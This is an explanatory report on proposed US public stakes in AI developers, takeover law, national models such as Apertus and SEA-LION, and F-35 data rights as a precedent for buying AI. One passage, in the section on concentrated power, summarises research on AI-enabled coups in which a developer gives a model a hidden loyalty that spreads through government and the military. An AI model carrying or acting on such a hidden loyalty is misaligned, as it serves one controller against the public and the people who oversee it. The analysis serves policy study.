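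Trump has liked the idea of public ownership for months without committing to a version of it. In June he told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, through which the public would become "a partner". According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for either plan.

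Trump said "I might" about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with *TIME*, which *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October. In late November he said he would have loved to take a stake in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have agreed a stake with either OpenAI or Anthropic.

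### What the government's existing stakes bring

For decades, the US government supported private industry with grants and tax breaks and generally avoided owning shares, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains. It bought stakes in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis, but with Congress's authorisation. Since 2025, the Trump administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies without a specific vote of Congress. That count comes from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, and appears in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, counts thirty deals worth $26.7 billion.

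The terms of these deals vary a lot. Some include warrants, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a set price.

| Company | What the government received | Control that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (chips) | About 10% of the shares, for up to $8.9 billion | Very little: no board seat, and a promise to vote with the board on most matters |
| GlobalFoundries (chips) | About 2% of the shares | A small minority vote at most |
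| Lithium Americas (mining) | Warrants for 5%, in return for deferring loan payments | No votes from the warrants until the government uses them |
| US Steel | A "golden share" with no direct financial stake | A veto over some company decisions |

The Intel stake is the largest of these deals and the closest to AI. Trump announced it in August 2025, days after calling for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Intel described the stake at the time as passive ownership, with no rights to special information. The government also gave up some power by dropping the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to an earlier $2.2 billion grant, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Under those terms, officials could have demanded money back if Intel had broken its promises, whereas as shareholders they can complain or sell.

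The size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it brings. The US Steel veto gives officials more say than 10% of Intel does, and the Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist* emphasises that the veto came without any direct financial stake. If the government wanted to stop an AI developer from moving its model weights abroad, a golden share with a veto on that decision would be far more useful than Altman's 5%.

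A government that bought 51% of the ordinary shares in OpenAI or Anthropic might still be unable to choose who runs the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Anthropic created a trust with special shares that allow it to elect much of the board. The government would also need to negotiate for board rights or pass a law to override the existing ones.

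### What a majority would cost

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, when its shares closed at $97.17, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. OpenAI is still private, and Stan put its value at $850 billion in June. For comparison, Congress authorised about $901 billion for national defence in fiscal year 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
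|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1,750 billion | $850 billion | $2,600 billion |
| Cost of 51% | $892.5 billion | $433.5 billion | $1,326 billion |
| 51% as a share of the defence budget | 99% | 48% | 147% |
| Value of a 5% gift | $87.5 billion | $42.5 billion | $130 billion |
| 5% as a share of the defence budget | 10% | 5% | 14% |

Buying a majority stake in both companies would cost almost as much as a year and a half of defence spending. The 5% gifts would be worth about a seventh of one year's defence budget, but the government would have to sell the shares to spend that money.

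The real price could be quite different. The OpenAI figure is old, and Anthropic's value rose by about 80% between June and its listing. If OpenAI's value had risen at the same rate, 51% of both companies would cost nearly $1.7 trillion. Buyers also usually pay more than the market price for control of a company, and a 30% premium on the table's figures would add about $400 billion. But Tangermann put Anthropic's value on the same day at only a little over $1.3 trillion, which would lower the combined cost to about $1.1 trillion.

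Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, about as much as a 51% stake in the company would cost. A government that bought the company would then have to meet those commitments, renegotiate them or let the company default.

All the federal stakes the Council on Foreign Relations has counted since January 2025 would together pay for about 1.5% of Anthropic. That seems reason enough to treat the Intel deal as a weak precedent for buying a frontier developer. The government could acquire a large holding only through a gift, a tax, or a takeover law that Congress was willing to fund.

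### What the law allows

A president probably could not seize an AI company by order. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and two months later the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute gave him this power, and Congress had rejected a proposal to grant a similar power in 1947.

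In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. When Congress has said nothing, his power depends on the circumstances. The steel seizure fell into the weakest category, even though the country was at war. Congress has given presidents some emergency powers over industry, including the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, but ordering a company to supply a product is very different from taking ownership of the company.

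Congress could pass a law to take over an AI company, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, which normally means the price a willing buyer would pay. Courts try to exclude any change in value caused by the government's own plan, so officials could not announce a takeover, wait for the shares to crash and then pay the lower price. A legal seizure would therefore cost about as much as a purchase. A harder case would arise if the government had first imposed safety rules that reduced the company's profits, because the owners and the government would dispute whether those rules were ordinary regulation or the first step of the takeover.

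The state might want only a copy of the weights. Developers keep these secret, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to be able to sell pesticides, and the agency could use the data when it considered rivals' applications and could publish some of it.

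The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark their submissions as trade secrets and the law guaranteed confidentiality, so using or disclosing that data could be a taking. The Court found no taking of data submitted after Congress changed the rules in 1978, because Monsanto had submitted it knowing how the agency might use it. The Court also refused to block the agency's actions, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

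A surprise demand for a developer's weights would therefore probably be expensive. Congress might avoid the cost by passing a law in advance that required developers to hand over a copy of the weights as a condition of releasing a powerful model. Developers would argue that this condition went too far, and could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it demanded and could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special favour. The government would answer that a dangerous model is more like a pesticide. But Monsanto handed over test data about its product, whereas the weights are the product itself, so I think the developers would have the better argument.

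Sanders's bill calls the transfer a tax so that the government would not have to compensate the owners. Courts rarely treat even high taxes as takings. But this one would take a half stake, in voting shares, in a small group of companies, and the owners would certainly argue that it was a seizure. They might also call it a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill describes it as an excise tax on AI activity, probably for this reason. No close precedent exists, and a lawsuit could take years.

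Altman's gift would raise fewer constitutional problems if it were voluntary. But companies that need permits, contracts or export approvals may find a request for shares hard to refuse. Trump proposed the Intel stake to a chief executive whose resignation he had just demanded.

### One project or several

The strongest safety argument for state ownership is that it could end a race between companies. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Taking less care makes a team faster but increases the chance of disaster if that team wins. A team with no competitors has no reason to take less care. Adding competitors can make a disaster more likely, especially when they would hate to see each other win and when taking less care matters more than skill for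 winning.

Surprisingly, teams in the model can also become more reckless when they know more about each other's progress. A leader that doesn't know how close the others are may stay fairly careful, while a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take a risk.

The model assumes that the first team to succeed wins everything, which may not be true of AI. It also doesn't clearly support nationalisation. If the US merged its developers into one, it would still be competing with China, and the two governments might distrust each other more than OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the merged project had a long lead, it could slow down and still finish first, but a government that had just created a Manhattan Project for AI might not want to.

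In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought leaned against centralising Western AGI development, mainly because it would put so much power in one place, but stressed that they were uncertain. They were unsure whether a single project would reduce racing overall, because it would remove competition at home but might push China to try harder. They were also unsure whether it would improve security, because one project would have fewer places to guard but would be a more attractive target.

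Sanders's plan might do less to reduce racing between AI companies than it appears to. Its commission would own half of each main competitor, so it could in theory tell them all to slow down together. However, the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies, and a joint slowdown could easily break this rule. The rule would protect customers from a government-run cartel, but Congress would need to write an exception if it wanted common ownership to reduce racing.

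Security is a stronger argument for government help than for government ownership. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to protect their weights from the most capable states. Those agencies can vet staff, share intelligence about attackers and test defences without owning a share in the developers. State ownership doesn't guarantee secrecy either, since Soviet spies infiltrated the government-run Manhattan Project.

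### The danger of concentrated power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a single controller of advanced AI might seize power. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might not need anyone else's agreement. A developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty to one person, and copies of it might then spread through the government and the army.

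The objection to a single state project that I find most convincing is that a president in charge of both the army and the only frontier model could misuse AI more easily than one who had to buy it from several companies, any of which could refuse or go to the press. But private ownership doesn't remove the danger, because the head of a company far ahead of its rivals could also misuse its model. Several developers under public supervision would probably be safer than a single owner, public or private.

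Sanders's bill contains some protections. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, its members could not own shares in AI companies, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. The limit on removal might not survive, because the Supreme Court has become much more sceptical of laws that restrict a president's power to dismiss officials. If a president could replace the commissioners at will, he would control half the votes in every major American AI company.

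Later governments can also use smaller stakes for purposes that whoever acquired them did not intend. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, who called the government's stakes in the AI supply chain a possible "point of leverage" for a future president of either party. Other former Biden officials have suggested that a Democratic president could follow Trump's example and pressure gun and oil companies. Supporters of a public stake should consider whether they would still want one if a politician they strongly oppose were voting the shares.

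### The public's claim and the government's conflict of interest

Sanders's moral argument is that AI companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations without asking or paying the hundreds of millions of people who created them. He calls AI a public resource, and his bill cites Alaska's fund, which has paid residents a share of the state's oil wealth for decades.

This is a good argument for compensation, but it doesn't clearly support a fund for Americans. A novelist whose books were used for training would get the same payment as someone who had never written a word, and a Kenyan journalist would get nothing. The bill would also apply to chipmakers, whose products were not trained on anyone's writing. Sanders's other argument, that the public should have a say in decisions that could put millions of people out of work, doesn't have this problem. A law could give the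 public that say without shares, though lawmakers may find it easier to vote against one dangerous decision at a time than to write rules for all of them in advance.

The public can share in the gains from AI without the government holding voting shares. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested higher taxes on companies or capital gains if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. One advantage of shares over a profits tax is that they gain value as soon as investors expect future profits. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) also argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes.

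Sanders says the public could not lose money if AI companies crashed, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. He is right about the purchase price, and the bill bans using the fund for bailouts. But if Congress used the fund to pay for housing or health care, a crash would leave those programmes short of money, and lawmakers would come under great pressure to rescue the companies.

The government would also profit from the success of companies it regulates. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that this gives the referee "a personal stake in the teams". Suppose officials expected that delaying a model for safety reasons would reduce its developer's value by 10%. If the public fund owned half of Anthropic at its November price, it would lose about $87.5 billion on paper, compared with under $9 billion if it owned 5%. A large stake might make regulators too lenient with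 every developer. If the government held stakes in only some developers, officials could also be harder on the rest.

Personal holdings make the conflict of interest worse. Fortune reported that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's investment had pushed up the price. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that his children manage the trust that holds his assets. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, limits the public conflict of interest by owning no more than 10% of any listed company, so it shares in the gains of thousands of firms without controlling any of them.

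### Talent, competition and foreign customers

A frontier developer's most valuable employees could find another job within days, and many receive much of their pay in shares. Sanders's bill would halve the portion of the company that their existing shares represent, and every new grant would dilute everyone else's holding twice as much. Some employees would stay because they believed in the work or the public mission, but others would leave to join a foreign company or start their own.

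A start-up with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with slightly more than $200 million would have to give up half its ownership, whether or not it made a profit. Founders might sell to a larger company early or hold back growth, and investors would pay less for shares from the beginning. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that the tax would slow innovation. The group generally favours lower taxes and lighter regulation, but its objection to the $200 million threshold seems right, and a tax that rose gradually with revenue would at least reduce the problem.

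Other critics told Columbia Gorge News that AI companies would move abroad. The bill would in many cases still cover a company that simply reorganised under a foreign parent, because the company would still count as American for tax purposes. It would be much less effective against a new foreign company that hired American researchers and raised money elsewhere.

Foreign customers might be the hardest to keep. A European hospital or an Asian ministry already has to trust an American developer to protect its data and keep the service running. If the US government appointed half the developer's directors, that customer would have reason to worry about spying, or about losing access during a trade dispute. Western governments have had similar worries about Chinese suppliers for years. An American public stake could therefore encourage other countries to build their own models, even ones worse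 than those they can buy today.

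## Governments that build their own language models

Some governments have built their own language models to depend less on American and Chinese companies. These models are weaker than the best commercial ones, so a government has to decide whether owning one is worth the cost when it could pay to use a better one or download a company's model for free.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and launched it in September 2025 (Allen, 2025, *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*). Switzerland already had the necessary computer, Alps, a public machine in Lugano with about 11,000 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, over four times as many as Venado at Los Alamos. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that the team wanted to know whether a publicly funded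 machine could handle AI training at this scale.

The team trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. Training the larger version took roughly 6 million chip-hours, equivalent to 4,096 chips running continuously for about two months.

Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers not to collect their pages. The Apertus team excluded sites whose owners had opted out by January 2025, even from older copies of the web. Developers normally correct a model on every token it predicts, but the team skipped some of these corrections so that Apertus could learn from a text without memorizing it word for word. This largely worked, even for passages repeated 128 times in training.

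Anyone can download the weights and training code of Apertus, a Swiss language model, along with what they need to rebuild its training data. Companies such as Meta usually release only the weights. The Apertus licence allows commercial use as well as research and teaching, according to PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar*.

The team also wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven principles. Among survey responses that either agreed or disagreed with the principles, 97% agreed. The team then trained Apertus to prefer answers that fitted the charter, using scores from Qwen3, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

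### How good it was, and who uses it

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) mostly compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download, not with closed ones such as GPT or Claude. The table shows some of their results for the versions trained to follow instructions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a short description.

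| Model | MMLU | MMLU in many languages | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in many languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 69.6% | 62.7% | 78.1% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 87.5% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 86.6% | 77.7% | 68.8% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 77.9% | 61.3% | 86.0% | 53.0% |

Apertus did well on common-sense tests, especially across languages, but scored much lower than the company models on tests of knowledge. Strict data rules probably explain part of the gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because OLMo 2 is also fully open and beat Apertus on the English exam questions with less than half as many weights.

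The most awkward result came from a test of knowledge about Switzerland that the team wrote. Before instruction training, the large Apertus model scored 60.2%, compared with 72.7% for Qwen2.5, so a country evidently can't assume that its own model will know the most about it.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that builds products on Apertus, estimates that the model launched about two years behind the best American ones (Swissinfo, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). His estimate seems credible partly because his firm has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

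By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, though many downloads never lead to regular use. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in several languages and is restricted in where it can send them. Liip, a Zurich software agency, has tested Apertus but not used it for clients, mainly because the model's answers too often go beyond what the sources support.

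Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also work with images and audio. In September the privacy company Proton began letting users of its AI assistant volunteer feedback to the Apertus team, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Large developers get this kind of feedback from their own customers. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version is already training on Alps and should appear in 2027, with improvements in coding, mathematics and multi-step tasks.

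### Singapore's change of course

In late 2022, Singapore decided to build a language model, mainly to learn how. AI Singapore, a state-backed research programme, trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch and released them in late 2023. They had only 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Meta's first Llama model was available to download, but its licence did not allow commercial use.

Companies soon released better models under looser licences, while training a competitive model from scratch became too expensive for a government team with a limited supply of data it could legally use. AI Singapore therefore switched to further training other developers' models on Southeast Asian languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. It built a 70-billion-parameter model this way, then moved to a 27-billion-parameter one because users in the region couldn't afford to run the larger model.

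The data was often the hard part. Staff had to interview people in the field about subjects such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers, and write new tests for languages that had none. AI Singapore has since adapted Apertus too, because researchers can see exactly what went into it.

### A framework for buying or building

Lu and colleagues wrote their paper for governments facing this choice. Several of the researchers helped build Apertus or SEA-LION, so they know the work first-hand but may also be inclined to think it worthwhile.

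Governments can buy a language model by paying for each request to a company's servers or for a private copy of the model. They can build one by training it from scratch or by adapting an open model, as Singapore does now. They can also combine the two by licensing a company's model and training it on their own data, or by keeping documents in a private database that a purchased model searches for answers.

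The paper has seven criteria. The table summarises what would push a government each way.

| Criterion | Reasons to buy | Reasons to build |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | The work is routine and suppliers are reliable | A foreign supplier could disrupt essential services |
| Privacy and security | The data is not very sensitive | The data must stay on the state's own machines |
| Cost | Use is light or hard to predict | Use is heavy and steady for years |
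| Economic development | Local firms need good AI quickly | The country wants research jobs and its own technology |
| Resources | Experts, chips or electricity are scarce | Strong universities and a public supercomputer exist |
| National fit | Companies already serve the main languages well | Local languages, laws or customs get poor service |
| Change over time | Building may soon be cheaper | Waiting would leave the country short of skills |

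Governments that build their own models pay up front for machines, data and specialists, and then for electricity, repairs, salaries and failed experiments. They may recover some of this money by charging businesses for access. Governments that buy access to a supplier's model spend little at first, but their bills grow with use and the supplier can raise its prices. Either group may later have to pay to move to another system.

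Lu and colleagues conclude that no answer suits every country. They expect most governments to buy models for ordinary tasks and seek more control over critical ones. Governments short of money or experts should usually adapt an open model, they argue. A government can also buy now and run small training projects to gain some experience in case it wants to build later. They advise governments to decide in advance what would make them reconsider, such as a price rise or a much better open model.

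This is sensible advice, but the paper doesn't weight the criteria, so a minister who already wants a national model could use them to justify one. The paper also makes an odd suggestion for setting a budget, which is to use the market value of companies that have built models of the desired quality as a rough guide. For a frontier model, that would be about $850 billion based on OpenAI or $1.75 trillion based on Anthropic, far more than the cost of training a model.

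### What the computing costs

The paper gives no dollar cost for Apertus, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.576 million on 2.788 million chip-hours for its V3 model, or $2 per chip-hour. The rate for a recent OLMo model is almost the same.

At $2 an hour, the 6 million chip-hours for Apertus would cost $12 million. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that developing a model, including experiments before the final run, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone. This would bring the total to between $14 million and $48 million. Neither figure includes salaries for the core team of 17 and dozens of other contributors.

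Singapore used 76,160 chip-hours to adapt Llama into its own 70-billion-parameter model. At the same rate of about $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $152,000, roughly one eightieth of the cost of the final Apertus training run.

If a government instead paid $20 a month for each official to use a commercial assistant, $12 million would cover 50,000 officials for a year and $48 million would cover 200,000. The subscription includes running the model, whereas the government would have to pay extra to run Apertus. So a small country would struggle to justify training a model from scratch just to serve its own civil servants. Training one is easier to justify if businesses, researchers and other governments use the model too, as some do with Apertus.

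The estimate also leaves out other uses of the computer. Apertus takes up a large share of Switzerland's public computing, and Lavrovsky acknowledges that people disagree about this. A failed project can be expensive even if it doesn't involve training a model. New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

### The argument over public AI in the United States

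Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, want the US government to go much further than Switzerland. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), they propose public data centres, public models and a large government staff of AI experts. They would also regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities.

They argue that a government with its own AI would be free of the conflicts of interest and whims of powerful private citizens. A contractor that objected to a policy on political grounds could not cut the government off from a critical service. Government experts would also be better at judging what companies were selling, and the companies might lower their prices if they knew the government had an alternative. They would also rather have accountable public employees encounter the most powerful systems first,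 since AI may prove dangerous.

Glenn Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and previously worked for a government contractor in supercomputing. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he argues that the biggest obstacle is staff. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he thinks such people don't exist in AI. The government would have to pay some AI staff more than it pays the president, and higher pay would not fix slow decisions or a culture that tolerates poor work. If Congress failed to pass a budget, a data centre full of expensive chips could sit idle for weeks.

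He also thinks the proposal ignores a good alternative. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have worked with companies on supercomputers for decades, and much of the software used to train AI is already open to everyone. He considers it hopeless for a government to compete directly with the largest AI companies.

The Apertus team completed a large training run on a public supercomputer, and universities supplied people who might never have joined a ministry. Lockwood's doubts about public capacity in general therefore look overstated. But the team built on Nvidia's training software, and the model was still about two years behind the frontier, so his case against a public frontier model looks strong.

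He was less persuasive about dependence. He asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical service over a political difference, and couldn't imagine a successful one doing so. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use makes it easier to imagine a company withholding service. Governments can also interrupt access. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, says Switzerland needs its own model because access to foreign AI is not guaranteed, and Blick cites the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic as a prominent example.

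### The Genesis Mission

The US government programme closest to public AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data on one platform and use them to train scientific models and AI agents. A scientific model need not be a language model; it might, for example, predict how a new material behaves.

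The programme depends on companies for general-purpose language models. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. The programme therefore looks more like the partnerships Lockwood favours than a public competitor to ChatGPT, although the specialised models could be publicly owned.

### What a weaker model is worth

A government that runs its own model can keep using it if a foreign supplier raises prices or leaves, and can process tax or immigration records on its own secure machines without sending them to a company. But it could get both benefits by downloading Llama or Qwen instead of building a model. Its copies would keep working even if Meta or Alibaba stopped releasing new versions, although they would gradually become outdated.

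A government that builds a model instead of downloading one knows what data went into it and can keep improving it after foreign companies lose interest. It can also ensure that small languages get attention. Its researchers learn how training works, which should help them question a supplier's claims. Singapore kept much of this benefit after it stopped training from scratch, so a country may need to train from scratch only once, or on a small scale.

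Bargaining power depends on the task. Ticino could plausibly threaten to replace a translation company with Apertus. A ministry that wants an AI system to repair complicated software can't make the same threat, because the supplier knows that Apertus is much worse at it.

A government also can't learn what the newest systems can do from a model two years behind the frontier. Officials worried about attackers using a model like Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws would need access to one of similar ability, both to test the danger and to find the flaws first. A government with its own model would also still depend on the chip industry, since Apertus and SEA-LION were both trained on Nvidia's chips.

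## The F-35 fighter and government rights in private technology

A government that buys a complicated system still has to repair, update and eventually replace it. Whether it can do this without the original supplier depends largely on its data rights, meaning its rights to use, change and share the technical data and software that come with the purchase. The Pentagon secured few of these rights for its F-35 fighter, and Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has warned about the results since 2014.

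### Who paid for development

Under a US defence contract, the government usually gets a licence to use the company's designs and software. The licence is broader if the government paid to develop them.

| Who paid | Name of the rights | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Unlimited | Use, change and share the material for any purpose, and let anyone else do the same |
| Both | Government-purpose | Use it freely within government and give it to other firms for government work, but not for commercial products; after five years, unless the contract sets another period, the rights become unlimited |
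| Company (technical data) | Limited | Use it within government, but not to manufacture the item; share it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Company (software) | Restricted | Run each copy on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it for its own use |

Officials apply this test to each separable part. Suppose the government paid for a new wing, but the company had already developed the pump inside it. The government could send the wing's drawings to any repair firm, but would normally have to keep the pump's drawings to itself.

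The government gets unlimited rights to some information no matter who paid to develop the technology. This includes a part's dimensions and performance, and the data needed to install, operate and maintain it or to train people to use it. However, Congress made an exception for detailed data on how a company manufactures something. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), some repairs require this data, which leads to disputes between the Pentagon and its contractors. GAO asked Congress to consider clarifying the rule.

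A right to use data is worth little if the contractor never has to deliver the data, so the contract must also list the drawings, manuals and programs that the government wants. Officials must then check what arrives. On the Navy's F/A-18 fighter programme, two people sample 5% of each delivery. They reject about 80% of deliveries because the contractor has put the wrong restrictions on the documents.

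For commercial software, by contrast, the government normally accepts the licence that the seller offers other customers, as long as it complies with federal law and meets the agency's needs. A company with millions of customers has little reason to write a special licence for one of them. Congress pushed agencies towards commercial products in the 1990s, partly to benefit from technology that other customers had already paid for.

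### What the Pentagon did not secure

Air Force Times' *GAO blasts contractor-led F-35 maintenance as costly, slow* (2023) traces some of the F-35's problems to an early decision not to obtain technical data from Lockheed Martin, the main contractor. According to Inside Defense, the military also gave up the ability to do support work itself or hire other companies to do it. The Pentagon often preferred contractor support at the time, and a buyer that expects the contractor to do repairs has less reason to pay for repair data.

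GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) draws on visits to three F-35 bases and a survey of all 15. Military mechanics often lacked even basic information such as part numbers, because the numbers were in a Lockheed database they could not open. All 14 bases that answered a question about this had to ask contractors for part numbers at least sometimes, and three always had to.

Manuals for the military's repair depots, which do the heaviest maintenance, were rarely detailed enough to follow. Mechanics who asked the contractor for guidance could wait up to 60 days for a reply, and longer for complex problems. On one deployment, a unit had to fly a manufacturer's representative to a ship by helicopter to fix an ejection seat.

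The Pentagon also lacked the source code, the human-readable form of a program that engineers need to change it. Lockheed and its subcontractors wrote all of the F-35's code, which runs to more than 8 million lines. Military programmers already maintain the software on other aircraft, but GAO found that they could not do the same for the F-35 without the source code.

Lockheed could not hand over all the data because its subcontractors own some of it. One major subcontractor was reluctant to share its data with the government, partly because it feared that Lockheed would get the data too. Such disputes have delayed some types of depot repair until about 2028.

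Without the data, the government also struggles to invite other companies to compete for repair work. This is a form of vendor lock-in, in which a customer depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much or take too long. In 2025 GAO found this problem in all five weapons programmes it examined. The Army, for example, failed to get unlimited rights in the basic Stryker armoured vehicle, and in 2024 it gave the original manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition.

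Lock-in can continue even after the government receives some data. An F-35 official told the auditors that the files the programme received were often out of date, because they were copied from the contractor's systems at one moment. To see current data, the programme has to pay for access to those systems.

### How much of the damage comes from missing data

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that US F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021 but only 44% in 2025. The share of time they could perform all their missions fell from 38% to 25%. The Pentagon expects to spend $1.6 trillion supporting the fleet until 2088. By the mid-2030s, the annual support cost will be about $1.2 billion (in 2012 dollars) more than the military services say they can afford.

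GAO attributes several problems to missing data, including slow troubleshooting, dependence on contractors for some corrosion repairs, and delays in moving repairs to military depots. By April 2023, the program office had completed 144 projects to help mechanics do more work themselves and planned another 114. Officials said many planned projects never started because the data cost too much or negotiations took too long.

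The auditors also found causes that had little to do with data rights. The Pentagon bought too few spare parts, some suppliers could not make enough of them, and the services preferred to spend money on new aircraft rather than on repair depots. Program officials said the lack of money for depots was historically the main reason for the depot delays. The Pentagon also bought aircraft while Lockheed was still developing them, so one group of depot workers was dealing with at least 14 versions of the F-35. Air Force officials blamed the fall in readiness in 2025 on late software for new aircraft, scarce parts, and corrosion.

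GAO does not estimate how much of the decline in readiness since 2021 comes from missing data. The share is probably less than half, because the Pentagon already lacked the data in 2021, when readiness was much higher. The lack of data may have become more harmful as the US fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800, but parts, money and software seem to explain the decline better. Missing data does more to explain why the Pentagon has found it so hard to take over the work or bring in another company.

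Dependence on Lockheed may also have weakened the Pentagon in contract talks. From 2020 to 2023, the Pentagon paid the company more than $114 million in performance bonuses while readiness and parts supply generally stagnated or got worse. The targets for full readiness were well below what the services needed, and officials told GAO that Lockheed had a lot of leverage in negotiations. The contract also let the two sides adjust the results for problems outside Lockheed's control, which is reasonable in principle, but these adjustments accounted for nearly half of the bonuses.

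Fixing the original mistake has taken a long time. GAO recommended a strategy for the F-35's intellectual property in 2014, and the programme released one in July 2025. In between, Defense Daily reported that the programme office was working with Lockheed on data rights terms for up to 375 new aircraft. The services must take over management of F-35 support by October 2027, but as of March 2026 the Pentagon was aiming to transfer responsibility for technical data by the end of 2028. The Pentagon's latest recovery plan would cost $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend, and GAO says it still does not solve the data access problem.

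### What a buyer of a frontier model gets by default

Private investors paid to develop most frontier models, so a government buyer would start with narrow rights even under the rules for weapons. But the government usually buys AI as a commercial product and gets the seller's standard terms. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that the terms depend heavily on how an agency buys. If an agency adds an AI assistant to an existing Microsoft or Google subscription, it would have to reopen the whole deal to change the AI terms. If it orders from a government-wide catalogue, it gets the terms the General Services Administration negotiated.

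An agency can negotiate a custom contract instead, but this is slower. The Pentagon can also use "other transactions", flexible agreements that are exempt from the usual procurement regulations. In 2025 it used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The companies can use the same flexibility to ask for restrictions of their own.

The table gives the usual position for an agency that uses a model on the developer's servers under standard business terms.

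| Item | What the agency usually gets |
|---|---|
| Model weights | No copy, only permission to send requests to the model |
| Training data | No copy, and often no detailed list of sources |
| Fine-tuned version (one trained further on the agency's examples) | Use of it on the developer's servers, but no copy of the new weights; the agency keeps its examples |
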